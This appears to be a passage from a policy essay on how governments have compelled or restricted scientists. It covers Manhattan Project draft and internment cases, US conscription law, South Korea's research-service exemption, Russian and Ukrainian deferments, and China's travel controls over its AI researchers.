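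The FBI had hidden a microphone in the home of Steve Nelson, a Communist organiser, and overheard a man called "Joe" describing the Berkeley research. Investigators came to believe that Joe was Joseph Weinberg, a close friend of Lomanitz. Army counterintelligence officers wanted both men away from the laboratory, though nobody ever charged Lomanitz with spying.

Lomanitz lost his deferment in the summer of 1943, just after Lawrence had given him more responsibility. John Lansdale, who had been in charge of the project's security, testified in 1954 that Lawrence had "yelled and screamed louder than anybody else" about it. Oppenheimer wired from Los Alamos that the Army was making a serious mistake, because nobody else at Berkeley could take over the work. Lomanitz looked for another war job that would keep him out of uniform but did not get one. The Army inducted him, and he served in the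 Pacific.

It is hard to imagine better-placed protectors than Lawrence, who had a Nobel Prize and ran one of the most important laboratories in the war effort, and Oppenheimer, who was directing the design of the bomb. But the Army paid for the laboratory and decided which of its staff to request draft deferments for, so the two men could only complain to the organisation that had made the decision.

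In September 1943 Lansdale asked Oppenheimer which people on the project had belonged to the Communist Party, and Oppenheimer named Lomanitz among others, as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* recounts from the hearing transcript. Yet in October Oppenheimer wrote to Lansdale supporting Lomanitz's wish to return to the project as a soldier. Eleven years later the Atomic Energy Commission cited this inconsistency among its reasons for denying Oppenheimer a clearance.

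The officers could presumably have told Lawrence to dismiss Lomanitz, but dismissing a union organiser invites questions. A call-up needed no explanation when millions of other men were getting one, and it put Lomanitz under military discipline. It only partly protected secrets, since he took what he already knew with him.

Lomanitz had almost no way to fight being drafted. In *Falbo v. United States*, decided in January 1944, the Supreme Court held that a man on trial for refusing to report could not defend himself by arguing that his draft board had misclassified him. Lomanitz's classification was also arguably correct, since he was a healthy, unmarried 21-year-old without a deferment, and the boards were supposed to call up such men.

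After the war Lomanitz earned a doctorate at Cornell under Richard Feynman. In 1949 he appeared before the House Un-American Activities Committee, defended his loyalty and declined to inform on others. A grand jury indicted him for contempt that December. He was acquitted in June 1951, but Fisk University had dismissed him from his teaching post, and he spent much of the decade doing manual work, including track maintenance for a railway. He did not get another academic job until 1962. The same suspicions led to these later troubles, though the draft board had little to do with them.

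### Leo Szilard

Szilard, a Hungarian, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped Albert Einstein write the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. He said his hobby was "baiting brass hats". General Leslie Groves, who took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942, met him in Chicago the following month and disliked him at once. Groves still called Szilard "a distinct menace to our success" more than twenty years later, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*.

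That October Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, tried to move Szilard out of it and then worried that he would walk away. On 28 October Groves drafted a letter for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, to send to the attorney general. Wellerstein (2015), in *The plot against Leo Szilard*, prints the draft from the project's files. Without accusing Szilard of doing anything, it describes him as an "enemy alien" and asks that he "be interned for the duration of the war" and handed over to the War Department.

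The label "enemy alien" was legally correct. The United States had been at war with Hungary since June, and Szilard did not become an American citizen until 1943. Under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, the government could detain him without charging him with a crime.

Accounts differ on what stopped the internment. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves held the letter back only because of a hasty telegram from Compton. Wellerstein says that Compton and Szilard had reached an agreement, so the letter was no longer needed. But in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William Lanouette's Interview*, Szilard's biographer says that Groves took his request as far as Stimson's office and that Stimson, on Compton's advice, told him, "You can't do that."

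All three versions could be partly true, if Groves raised the matter in person and left the letter in his files. The evidence for Compton's part is stronger than the evidence for Stimson's refusal, because Compton appears in every version. The story of the refusal seems to come from Groves's own memory.

It is also unclear why Stimson would have refused. None of these accounts mentions constitutional scruples, though he may have had them, and the law supported Groves. Practical reasons would have been enough. Groves badly needed Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian and a close friend of Szilard's, and arranged lunches at Chicago hotels partly to keep him happy. Locking up Szilard would have alarmed Wigner and probably every other refugee in the laboratory. Wellerstein remarks that you can't lock up all your scientists and expect to get a bomb. Five weeks after the date on the draft, Szilard watched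 the first sustained nuclear chain reaction in a Chicago squash court.

Groves settled for keeping Szilard close. This was already an accepted way to handle distrusted scientists. Vannevar Bush, the head of war research, had written in February 1942 that it was better to hire a doubtful man and put him under oath than to leave him "entirely without control". In a 1945 memo, Groves claimed to have retained Szilard "at a large salary solely for security reasons", though the Army took him off the payroll for part of 1943 and 1944 during a quarrel over his patent on the chain reaction. Szilard wanted several thousand dollars to cover his expenses, but Groves didn't want to pay anything for the patent. Szilard compared one of their meetings to facing a man with a bulge in his raincoat pocket that might be a fist or a gun. He signed over the patent once the Army agreed to pay his expenses.

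Army agents followed him throughout. In June 1943 security officials recommended ending the surveillance. Groves refused "despite the barrenness of the results". He argued that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on something vital, a standard by which no suspect could ever clear himself.

Szilard still spoke out, and in July 1945 he circulated a petition against using the bomb on Japan. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* describes a letter Groves wrote that day to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser and once Szilard's employer at Oxford. Groves hoped for evidence he could use against Szilard, but nothing came of it. Szilard was a citizen by then, so he could no longer be interned. After the war he wanted a job at the new Argonne National Laboratory and did not get one, which the Department of Energy attributes largely to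 Groves's influence.

The Alien Enemies Act is still in force. It covers citizens of a hostile country who are 14 or older and have not become US citizens, and it applies during a declared war with that country or an invasion or "predatory incursion" by its government. President Trump invoked it in March 2025 against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. The Supreme Court ruled the next month that people held under it must have notice and a chance to seek release through habeas corpus. If the United States were at war with China, the government could use the Act to detain a Chinese researcher with a green card without alleging that she had done anything wrong, but could not use it against a naturalised colleague.

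### The Special Engineer Detachment

The Army removed Lomanitz from the project by drafting him in the same months that it was drafting other technicians to work on it. On 22 May 1943 it created the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of initially 334 soldiers with scientific or technical training, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex. By September 1945 more than 1,800 of its members were at Los Alamos and over 1,200 at Oak Ridge, where the project enriched its uranium. At the peak, 42 percent of the workforce at Los Alamos wore an Army uniform. *SED Alumni*, an abstract for a physics conference, puts the Los Alamos contingent at a few hundred at most, which is far too low for the end of the war.

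Recruiters searched the Army's college training programme and a national register of scientists, and asked colleges which of their graduates had gone into the forces. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that nine of the 30 mechanical engineers who finished one Army course at the University of Maryland went to the Manhattan Project.

The Detachment also solved part of the deferment problem. When the project could not persuade a draft board to spare a civilian scientist, or chose not to try, it could let the Army draft him and then have him posted to Los Alamos. Oppenheimer wanted this for Lomanitz in October 1943. The Army could have sent him back within weeks, so keeping him away was deliberate.

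About 29 percent of the men had college degrees, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Many worked alongside the scientists, and others were machinists or electronics technicians. The Army excused them from drill and let them become non-commissioned officers. A private earned $50 a month, far less than a civilian doing similar work, but for many the alternative was the infantry. Val Fitch, whose recollections appear in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton, Einstein, and the Bomb*, arrived as an enlisted man and later won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

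This is fairly good evidence that conscription can produce useful technical work, at least when the conscripts believe in the war and find the job more interesting than anything else the Army would give them. It is weaker evidence about original research, because senior civilians led most of it. Military service also did not guarantee loyalty. David Greenglass, a machinist, and Theodore Hall, a young physicist, both served in the Detachment and passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. The officers who were so worried about Lomanitz and Szilard did not catch Greenglass or Hall during the war.

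### Who could be drafted today

The president cannot start a draft alone. The Military Selective Service Act bars inductions after 1 July 1973, except of men whose earlier deferments have ended, so Congress would have to pass a new law. Registration continues, but only so that a draft could begin quickly.

Men aged 18 to 25 must register for the draft if they are citizens, green-card holders or living in the country without legal status. The usual justification for exempting men on temporary visas is that, as visitors, they owe any military service to another country. The exemption lasts only while they keep their status, so a 23-year-old student who drops out and overstays his visa has to register.

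A man who does not register for the draft can in theory go to prison for up to five years, though the government has prosecuted nobody for this since the 1980s. For immigrants, the more realistic danger is that officials may refuse to naturalise a man who knowingly failed to register. Another rule permanently bars a foreigner from citizenship, with a few exceptions, if he requests and receives an exemption from American military service because he is a foreigner.

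Under the defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025, the Selective Service System must automatically register eligible men from federal records, starting in December 2026. Men will no longer have to register themselves, and fewer immigrants should lose their chance of citizenship by not knowing the rule. The change does not make it legally easier to start a draft. A man on a temporary visa might want to check that the government has not registered him by mistake.

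A draft along these lines would miss most frontier-lab researchers, because it would exclude women, anyone over 25 and everyone on a temporary visa. But Congress could presumably pass a special draft for machine-learning engineers, as it did for doctors and dentists in 1950. That draft reached men up to the age of 50, and the Selective Service System still keeps a standby plan for calling up health workers of both sexes.

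The existing Act also allows the president to defer men whose research or other work he considers necessary to the national interest. President Nixon ended most new job-based deferments in 1970, but a future president could restore them in any new draft. Officials could then use deferments to reward or punish researchers, as they could in 1943.

After the war, it became harder for officials to pass off punitive draft decisions as routine. The legal historian Jeremy Kessler's *Fortress of Liberty* explains that, in the following decades, lawyers came to think draft decisions were made with too little process and were too hard to challenge in court. Judges began to intervene. In 1967 a federal appeals court ruled for two University of Michigan students whose boards had revoked their deferments after they joined a sit-in at a draft office. The next year the Supreme Court held, in *Oestereich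 v. Selective Service*, that a board could not strip a divinity student of his exemption for returning his registration card in protest.

These rulings would help a researcher who could show that officials had ended his deferment because of his opinions. They would have helped Lomanitz less, because the Army could have said that it no longer needed him. In a similar dispute, *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953), the Army had conscripted a psychiatrist under the doctors' draft and then denied him a commission because he would not say whether he had been a Communist. The Court refused to order either a commission or his release, reasoning that judges should not run the Army.

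### What the Defense Production Act leaves out

The government has a stronger hold over companies than over their employees. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal can bring a fine or up to a year in prison. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in their dispute over the military's use of Claude.

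But the Act gives the president this power over contracts "other than contracts of employment". Without that exception, the power would cover an engineer's contract with her employer, and the president could in principle order her to work for a defence firm before she worked for anyone else. Congress had recently refused to give presidents that kind of power. Roosevelt asked for a national service law that would have let him direct civilians into war jobs. The House passed a version in 1945 and the Senate rejected it. The following year President Truman asked for authority to draft striking railway workers into the Army, and the Senate rejected that too.

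So the government could order a lab to supply a model, and the lab could ask its staff to build it, but any of them could resign. That is a realistic option for an American engineer with savings, but less so for a colleague on an H-1B, because the Act's exclusion doesn't change the immigration rules that make it hard for her to leave.

The Thirteenth Amendment, which forbids involuntary servitude except as a punishment for crime, underlies the exclusion. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in practice made it a crime for a worker to take an advance on his wages and then quit. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), the Court defined involuntary servitude, for the purposes of a criminal statute, as work compelled by the use or threat of physical force or legal coercion.

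The Supreme Court has allowed exceptions to the ban on involuntary servitude for duties owed to the state. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), it upheld a Florida law that made men work on the roads for a few days a year. Two years later, in the *Selective Draft Law Cases*, it held that military conscription was not involuntary servitude. It has never had to decide whether Congress could conscript civilians for a private employer, because Congress has never passed such a law.

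The most defensible way for a government to compel AI researchers would therefore be to copy the Special Engineer Detachment. It would draft them as soldiers under a new act of Congress and post them to a military laboratory, or perhaps to their old workplaces. Ordering a civilian to stay at OpenAI under threat of prison would be much harder to defend.

### Volunteers in uniform and on call

Recent schemes rely on volunteers. In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, OpenAI's then chief product officer Kevin Weil, and its former chief research officer Bob McGrew. They were to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year and were exempt from ordinary basic training. Critics mostly worried that the executives would gain influence over the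 Army, since their companies sell to the military or would like to. The Army said the men would not work on matters involving their own employers.

The arrangement also gives the government some hold over the four. The government can order reserve officers to active duty in a war or national emergency. While on duty, they are subject to military law, which punishes officers for "contemptuous words" about the president. This hardly matters for a few hours of advice a month, but it would matter more if the Army commissioned hundreds of working researchers on the same terms.

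The AI National Security Strategic Reserve is meant to be larger and civilian. In the June 2026 memorandum that also offered labs help with vetting, Trump told the head of the Office of Personnel Management to "initiate efforts" within 120 days to set up a reserve of AI experts from outside government. They would support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the accompanying White House fact sheet, promises "top non-governmental experts" but does not say how officials will choose them.

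Small Wars Journal (2026) called the idea "novel and untested" and listed the time it takes to clear people among the practical problems. But the idea has a precedent in the National Defense Executive Reserve, which President Eisenhower set up in 1956 under an amendment to the Defense Production Act. Its members were business people who agreed to fill government posts in an emergency. Clearance times are a real problem, because an expert whose investigation takes eight months can't help in a crisis that lasts three weeks. Officials would therefore have to clear reservists in advance, which would let them withdraw those lab researchers' access to secrets later. Most of the labs' foreign staff could not join the reserve.

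The 120 days ran out on 3 October 2026. The Office of Personnel Management does not appear to have published rules, terms of service or a list of members since then. It may still have met the deadline, because the memorandum only required it to begin. Open questions include whether reservists would be paid, whether an employer could refuse to release them, and whether a member could turn down a particular assignment.

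How voluntary the reserve is would depend on the answer to the last question. As written, the memorandum contains no power to compel anyone, and its other staffing instructions concern recruitment, pay and training. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* likewise describes a scheme for using private-sector talent as needed and mentions no duty to serve. No current proposal in Congress or from the administration seems to require AI researchers to work for the government, as soldiers or civilians.

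## Military-service exemptions for researchers in South Korea

South Korea conscripts almost all healthy young men, most of them for 18 months in the army. Since the 1970s it has also let some scientists and engineers work in an approved laboratory instead, currently for three years. These men live as civilians and draw a salary, but a researcher who loses his job may have to enlist. South Korea sets these conditions by statute and applies them in peacetime, whereas Rossi Lomanitz's wartime deferment lasted only as long as American officials kept asking for it.

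### Who gets a place

Under the *Military Service Act*, men can enter the scheme in two main ways. A man with a master's degree or a doctorate can take a job at an approved research institute, or a doctoral student in the sciences can enter once he has finished his coursework. Either way, he must be able to complete the three years by the age of 35. He has to apply, so officials cannot assign him to a laboratory against his will.

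The Military Manpower Administration, the agency that runs conscription, approves the institutions and decides how many researchers each may take. The Act allows this only as far as the armed forces can spare the men. For 2026 the agency offered 2,300 places, 1,100 for doctoral students and 1,200 for company research institutes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Military Manpower Administration Allocates 6,300 Industrial Support Personnel for Next Year* (2025). *韓國兵役政策* (楊, 2026) reports the same totals for 2027.

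Exemption places at ordinary universities are scarce. *2026년도 전기 자연계 대학원 전문연구요원 편입대상자 선발 공고* (2026), a notice from the national research foundation (한국연구재단), allocates 530 places among 112 graduate schools, an average of fewer than five each. Candidates compete on their grades, an English test and a certificate in Korean history, while KAIST and the other state science institutes choose their own researchers. The army also needs a larger share of young men as their number falls. South Korea had about 311,000 men aged 19 in 2020 and expects 243,000 in 2030.

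### The new places for AI

In June 2026 the agency reserved 240 of the 1,200 master's-level places for AI researchers in 2027. The total did not rise, so other fields will have fewer. Half of the 240 are for large companies, which had received no new researchers since 2013, when the government decided to concentrate the scheme on smaller firms. The government wants to keep AI specialists in the country and help Korean industry find staff, according to 윤 (2026), *AI 연구하며 병역 이행…대기업 병역 특례 14년 만에 다시 열린다*. The large-company places will be offered only from 2027 to 2029.

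By September the science ministry had recommended nine laboratories at four companies, which had asked for 81 researchers in total. The list in 박 (2026), *과기정통부, 이공계 대기업 9개 연구소 'AI병역특례' 81명 선정*, shows that LG Electronics asked for 61, some for laboratories that study water, food and clothing. HD Hyundai Robotics asked for ten, and Samsung Electronics and the medical-equipment maker Samsung Medison asked for five each. The Military Manpower Administration still had to make the final selection.

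Few of these men are likely to train large models. Samsung Research, which develops Samsung's own language models, asked for two people. Naver and SK Telecom, which also build large models, are not on the list, and neither is LG AI Research, the LG group's main AI laboratory.

Strict conditions probably explain part of the shortfall against the 120 places. A large company must spend at least 5 percent of its sales on research, work in a field where it does not compete directly with smaller firms, and prove its research results. Some applicants did not meet these conditions. Hwang Jung-a, the member of parliament who obtained the list, calls them too rigid. But Samsung Electronics met them and still wanted only five researchers. A company that can easily hire engineers who have already served has less need for men who come with so many restrictions.

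### Three years in the laboratory

The Military Manpower Administration supervises researchers closely under the rules in its guide for doctoral researchers, *2025 박사과정 전문연구요원 복무 안내서* (2025). A researcher must normally be in the approved laboratory from nine to six, though he can arrange flexible hours totalling 40 a week. He may not run a company or become an assistant professor. He needs permission to go abroad and may spend at most a year there on research, of which only three months count towards his service. Joint research with a foreign institution counts only if his own institution signs the contract and shares ownership of the results.

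Doctoral students who joined from 2023 onwards must earn the degree within two years and then finish their service somewhere else, such as a company laboratory. They cannot choose to move before they have the doctorate. Officials can also refuse a transfer that would halt an important project or might leak core technology to another laboratory in the same field. These rules protect the employer much as a non-compete clause would, except that a man who breaks them risks being called up. Researchers who join a company directly must also stay there unless it closes or loses its approval, or the regional conscription office agrees to a move.

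| What happens | Consequence for a doctoral researcher |
|---|---|
| He resigns or the institution dismisses him | The regional office cancels the exemption, unless he contests a dismissal in time |
| He misses eight or more days without permission | Cancellation and up to three years in prison |
| He misses fewer than eight days | He makes up the days and serves five more for each one |
| The institution closes or loses its approval | He has three months to find another, or six at most |
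| He does not finish the doctorate in two years | Cancellation, unless he gets extra time, which does not count as service |
| He leaves the country without permission | Cancellation and a criminal complaint |

### Dismissal

An employer must report a dismissal or resignation within 14 days, and the regional office must then cancel the exemption. If the researcher challenges his dismissal before the labour commission or a court, officials may wait for the outcome, but only if he asks them to on a separate form within 30 days of losing his job. The agency's guide describes a researcher who won his unfair-dismissal claim but still lost his exemption because he had not filed the form.

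A researcher who settles a dispute over his dismissal keeps his exemption, but the months he spent on the dispute count as service only if the employer admits that the dismissal was unfair.

The threat of losing an exemption shrinks with each month served, because officials give credit for that time when they cancel one. A man who has done 12 of his 36 months has two thirds of his obligation left, so he would owe 12 of the army's 18 months. After 27 months he would owe four and a half, and because that is less than six, officials can send him to civilian social service instead of the army.

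South Korea exempts some of its citizens from military service while they work as researchers. An employer can cause the exemption to be cancelled by ending a researcher's job, and the researcher then has to enlist. Foreign workers on H-1B visas in the United States would be in a similar position if the government abolished the grace period they get after losing a job.

### Who could misuse it

Korean officials have less freedom to single out a researcher than American officials have with a visa. The Act lists the grounds for cancellation, such as fraud, absence, unauthorised travel and leaving the job, and a researcher's opinions are not among them. Officials have more discretion over institutions, because they choose which ones to approve and can take places away for poor supervision. The defence minister can also, with the president's approval, change the length of research service by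 up to a year to meet the forces' needs, and an employer could do nothing about an extension.

An official who wanted to punish someone could probably find a pretext, because there are so many rules on hours, travel and duties that an inspector might find a breach in almost anyone's records.

A professor is better placed to abuse the scheme than an official. If a professor makes a researcher do office work or sales, the regional office extends the researcher's service, even though the researcher was following instructions. The researcher avoids this penalty if he reports the breach under his own name within 30 days and investigators then act against the institution. But the professor has a large say in whether he gets his doctorate, and since 2023 his exemption has also depended on getting it. The agency's counsellors can investigate mistreatment and arrange a transfer, though it is unclear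 how they could transfer a student who may not move before graduating.

Some men have abused a related scheme for technicians. The singer Psy, later famous for "Gangnam Style", did his service at a software company in the early 2000s. In 2007 the authorities decided that he had neglected the work and made him serve again as an ordinary soldier.

Researchers in the scheme earn more than conscripts, but the gap has narrowed. A sergeant's monthly pay rose from about 676,000 won in 2022 to 1.5 million in 2025, which is roughly 70 percent of the full-time minimum wage. It is less clear whether researchers in the scheme earn less than colleagues who are free to resign. This would be expected, because the rules make it hard for them to take another job offer and so leave them little bargaining power.

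Many small companies also depend on the scheme. At the end of 2019, 52 percent of the young male researchers with a postgraduate degree at small and medium-sized firms were serving in it. This gives the firms a strong reason to keep these men, which should make arbitrary dismissals less common, and an equally strong reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

### Does it keep researchers in the country?

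The main argument for the scheme is that military service interrupts a scientist's career at a bad moment. Eighteen months away matters more in AI than in most subjects because so much of a researcher's knowledge goes out of date in that time. Many young men would also give up a lot to avoid the army. 楊 cites a 2022 survey in which 62 percent of men aged 18 to 29 called military service a waste of time.

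박 reports the complaint that the 2013 decision to exclude large companies drove some researchers abroad, but gives no figures. A good test would compare emigration rates after ten years between men who narrowly won a place and men who narrowly missed one. Until that is done, it is hard to say how many of those who stayed would have left without the exemption.

The scheme delays departures. A graduate who wants to work in California can enlist and leave after 18 months, but if he takes the exemption he has to stay for 36. The longer stay matters less to a doctoral student, who would have spent much of that time in the laboratory anyway. After the 36 months, the exemption no longer gives researchers a reason to stay.

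Leaving South Korea without serving is difficult. Men aged 25 or over who have not served need permission to go abroad. Yoo Seung-jun, a pop star who became an American citizen in 2002 shortly before his call-up, was still barred from South Korea more than 20 years later. A researcher with parents in Seoul would have to take the risk of a similar ban seriously.

### Deferments in Ukraine and Russia

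In Ukraine and Russia, a man without an exemption may be sent to the front. Companies that the Ukrainian government considers critical, including many technology firms, can "reserve" employees to shield them from mobilisation. An employer can usually reserve up to half of its eligible staff and generally has to pay well above the minimum wage to qualify. A man loses the protection if he leaves the job or the company loses its critical status. He cannot easily emigrate, because Ukraine has barred most men of military age from leaving since the invasion of February 2022.

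Russia left its borders open and tried to persuade its programmers to stay. In March 2022 it offered IT workers cheap mortgages and a deferment from ordinary conscription. The deferment covered men with a relevant degree who worked at government-accredited companies, and most needed to have been there for 11 of the previous 12 months. When President Putin mobilised reservists that September, the Defence Ministry exempted some specialists in IT, telecommunications, banking and the media. Employers submitted the names, so freelancers had no one to apply for them.

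Many IT specialists left Russia anyway. In December 2022 Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, told parliament that about 100,000 of them, a tenth of the workforce, had gone abroad and not come back. He added that 80 percent of those who left still worked for Russian companies. He had reason to play down the loss.

Independent evidence supports this. Johannes Wachs, a researcher in Budapest, tracked the locations software developers listed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By November 2022, 11.1 percent of those who had been in Russia before the war listed a new country, compared with 2.8 percent of developers from other countries in the region. Another 13.2 percent of the Russian group had hidden their location. The developers who left had been more active and worked with more people than those who stayed.

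Fear of military service was only one reason IT workers left. An industry association estimated that 50,000 to 70,000 had already gone by late March, six months before the mobilisation, as sanctions took effect and foreign employers moved their staff out. The September call-up must have led more to leave. The Defence Ministry announced its exemption two days after Putin's speech, when men were already queuing at the borders, and some who should have qualified reportedly received call-up papers anyway.

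Some Russian politicians then wanted to stop emigrants from working remotely for Russian companies. Shadaev's ministry opposed a general ban, fearing that the emigrants would go to foreign employers instead.

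## China's hold over its own AI researchers, at home and abroad

China has been moving towards controlling whether its AI researchers can leave, whereas Russia let its programmers leave and then argued about whether they could keep working for Russian companies. Since early 2025, news organisations have reported that some Chinese AI researchers must hand in their passports or ask permission before they travel. American officials also argue that Beijing can give orders to Chinese citizens who work at American labs. The evidence for the travel limits is fairly good, though much of it comes from unnamed sources. The argument about researchers abroad rests on a broadly worded law, and there is very little evidence of how China has used it.

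### Passports and travel advice in 2025

The Chinese lab DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. About six weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that American authorities might detain them. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return.

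In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of some research staff. *China Locks Down AI Talent*, a post on the trade blog AI Tool Briefing, attributes the practice to the staff's access to material that might count as state secrets. It dates the practice to December 2025, months after The Information reported it.

The Journal's sources described advice from the state, while The Information's described action by an employer. China's passport law forbids any organisation to withhold a passport illegally, but state bodies have long collected the passports of staff in sensitive posts. High-Flyer may have adopted the practice on its own initiative or at officials' suggestion. Either way, a researcher who demanded her passport back would have risked her job.

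### Approval before travel in 2026

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies were requiring some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. According to AI Tool Briefing, the requirement covers researchers, founders and senior executives, whatever their destination. Officials select people by the strategic importance of their work more than by job title. An engineer who knows how DeepSeek trains its models might need permission for a holiday in Singapore when a vice-president in another department would not. Neither company had commented by the end of May.

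China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state-owned companies (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控*). In September, Bloomberg reported that officials had also begun to require approval for some relatives' trips. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, summarising that report, describes them as spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies. It is unclear whether ordinary researchers' families face the same rule, but Bloomberg's sources expect the list of restricted people to grow.

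A researcher on an approved trip is more likely to come back if his wife and children are still in China. 吳 reports speculation that officials want to prevent whole families from fleeing, although the stated purpose is to stop technology leaking abroad.

Nearly all these accounts come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so their repetition in other articles adds little evidence. But the Chinese government has published rules that would support such restrictions.

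### The exit rules of September 2026

Since 15 September 2026, regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, have let officials ban citizens from leaving the country if they are considered a danger to "industrial or technological security", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Officials can also stop people from leaving if they break the rules on importing and exporting technology. Citizens who do something illegal abroad can be barred from leaving China again for six months to three years after they return.

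An exit law in force since 2013 already let government departments stop citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security. The new regulations mainly make explicit that national security includes technology, though 吳 treats them as the legal basis for tightening the limits on AI staff. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, told AFP that the regulations' terms can be "vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China applies them only from actual cases.

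*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. An account affiliated with state television said that foreigners could still use Chinese models online and that the controls were aimed at transfers of the underlying technology. A researcher who joins a foreign lab and describes how her old team trained a model might be making such a transfer. It is unclear whether officials would see it that way, but if they did, they could stop her from leaving the next time she visited China.

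| Measure | Who is covered | Who enforces it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States (2025) | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | Government officials | Unnamed sources |
| Holding of passports (2025) | Some DeepSeek research staff | The parent company, High-Flyer | Unnamed sources |
| Approval before travel (2026) | Selected researchers, founders and executives at private companies | Government agencies | Unnamed sources |
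| Approval for relatives (2026) | Spouses and children of certain executives | Government agencies | Unnamed sources |
| Exit bans over technology (from 15 September 2026) | Any citizen whom officials consider a danger, or who breaks technology export rules | The state | Published regulations |

Alibaba cannot give a researcher permission to leave China if the government withholds it. If officials never answer her request, she has no decision to appeal. By contrast, the American government had to issue a restraining order against Qian Xuesen before it could keep him in the country, so he at least knew he was barred from leaving.

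Officials became more worried about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo. But the policy may also drive some people away. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg concluded that ambitious researchers may now have to choose early in their careers between staying and going abroad. A doctoral student who expects to need permission for every conference once she becomes important has a reason to leave before then.

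### The National Intelligence Law

China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law in June 2017. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help, and Article 10 lets them operate abroad as well as in China. Anyone who obstructs their work faces up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime. The law also requires the agencies to respect human rights and citizens' lawful interests.

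Lawyers disagree about how much the phrase "in accordance with the law" limits the duty under China's intelligence law. In 2018 the telecommunications company Huawei gave American regulators an opinion from two lawyers at Zhong Lun, a Beijing firm. The lawyers argued that Chinese law did not let officials order Huawei to plant secret access points in its equipment, and that the intelligence law did not apply to the company's foreign subsidiaries or their employees. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that such limits mean little when no independent court would protect a company that refused.

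Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, reads Article 7 as a general statement of duty. He thinks foreigners give it too much attention, since the authorities can pressure people in other ways. Clarke and Daum disagree about some of the text, but both their views imply that repealing Article 7 would do little to make Chinese researchers safer.

The law does not explicitly limit a citizen's duty to Chinese territory. Mannheimer Swartling, a Swedish law firm, concluded in 2019 that the duty applies to Chinese citizens living abroad. But China cannot arrest an engineer in San Francisco for refusing, and she could go to an American prison if she agreed. To enforce the duty, Chinese officials would need leverage inside China, such as her parents, her property or her next trip home.

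China does not recognise dual nationality, and a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and takes another nationality loses Chinese nationality. The legal duty should therefore end when a researcher becomes an American, but the threat to her parents would remain.

### Relatives and visits home

Chinese agents have used relatives in this way, though the best-documented cases do not involve AI researchers. In 2017 they brought an elderly man from China to New Jersey to persuade his son, a former official accused of corruption, to return. The following year, two men left a note at the son's house promising that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the campaign.

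Officials have also pressed families to keep students quiet. Amnesty International interviewed 32 students from China and Hong Kong at universities in Europe and North America for a 2024 report. Almost a third said officials had harassed their families over their activism abroad. These accounts show that officials can find the parents of students who are politically active abroad, but the sample was small and consisted largely of people with reason to fear the authorities, so the proportion cannot be generalized to all Chinese students.

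Visits to China make it easier for intelligence officers to approach a researcher. In 2017 a university in Nanjing invited an engineer from GE Aviation to give a talk and paid his expenses. Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, had arranged the invitation and later asked the engineer for technical information about aircraft engines. The FBI learned of the contact and used the engineer to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him. In 2022 an American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison, and he returned to China in a prisoner exchange two years later. Xu used flattery and money to recruit the engineer, and there was no sign that he mentioned any law.

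The September exit rules could make a visit to China riskier for someone at an American lab. A researcher on an H-1B might lose her job during an exit ban of even six months, and her visa might expire. Her employer could keep paying her but could not bring her back. An official might be able to pressure her just by mentioning a ban over tea. She would then have to decide whether to answer a few questions about her work or risk being kept from her job and home in California.

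There seems to be no public case of Beijing using the National Intelligence Law to make a Chinese citizen at an American AI lab hand over secrets. Such pressure would be hard to detect, since the researcher would have strong reasons to hide it and the agency would never announce it. Coercion of this kind is plausible, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say how common it is.

### The Pentagon's declaration about Anthropic's staff

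In a court declaration dated 17 March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including many from China, and that this increased the risk from adversaries if those employees complied with China's National Intelligence Law. The declaration was part of a lawsuit Anthropic brought after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had applied the label after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

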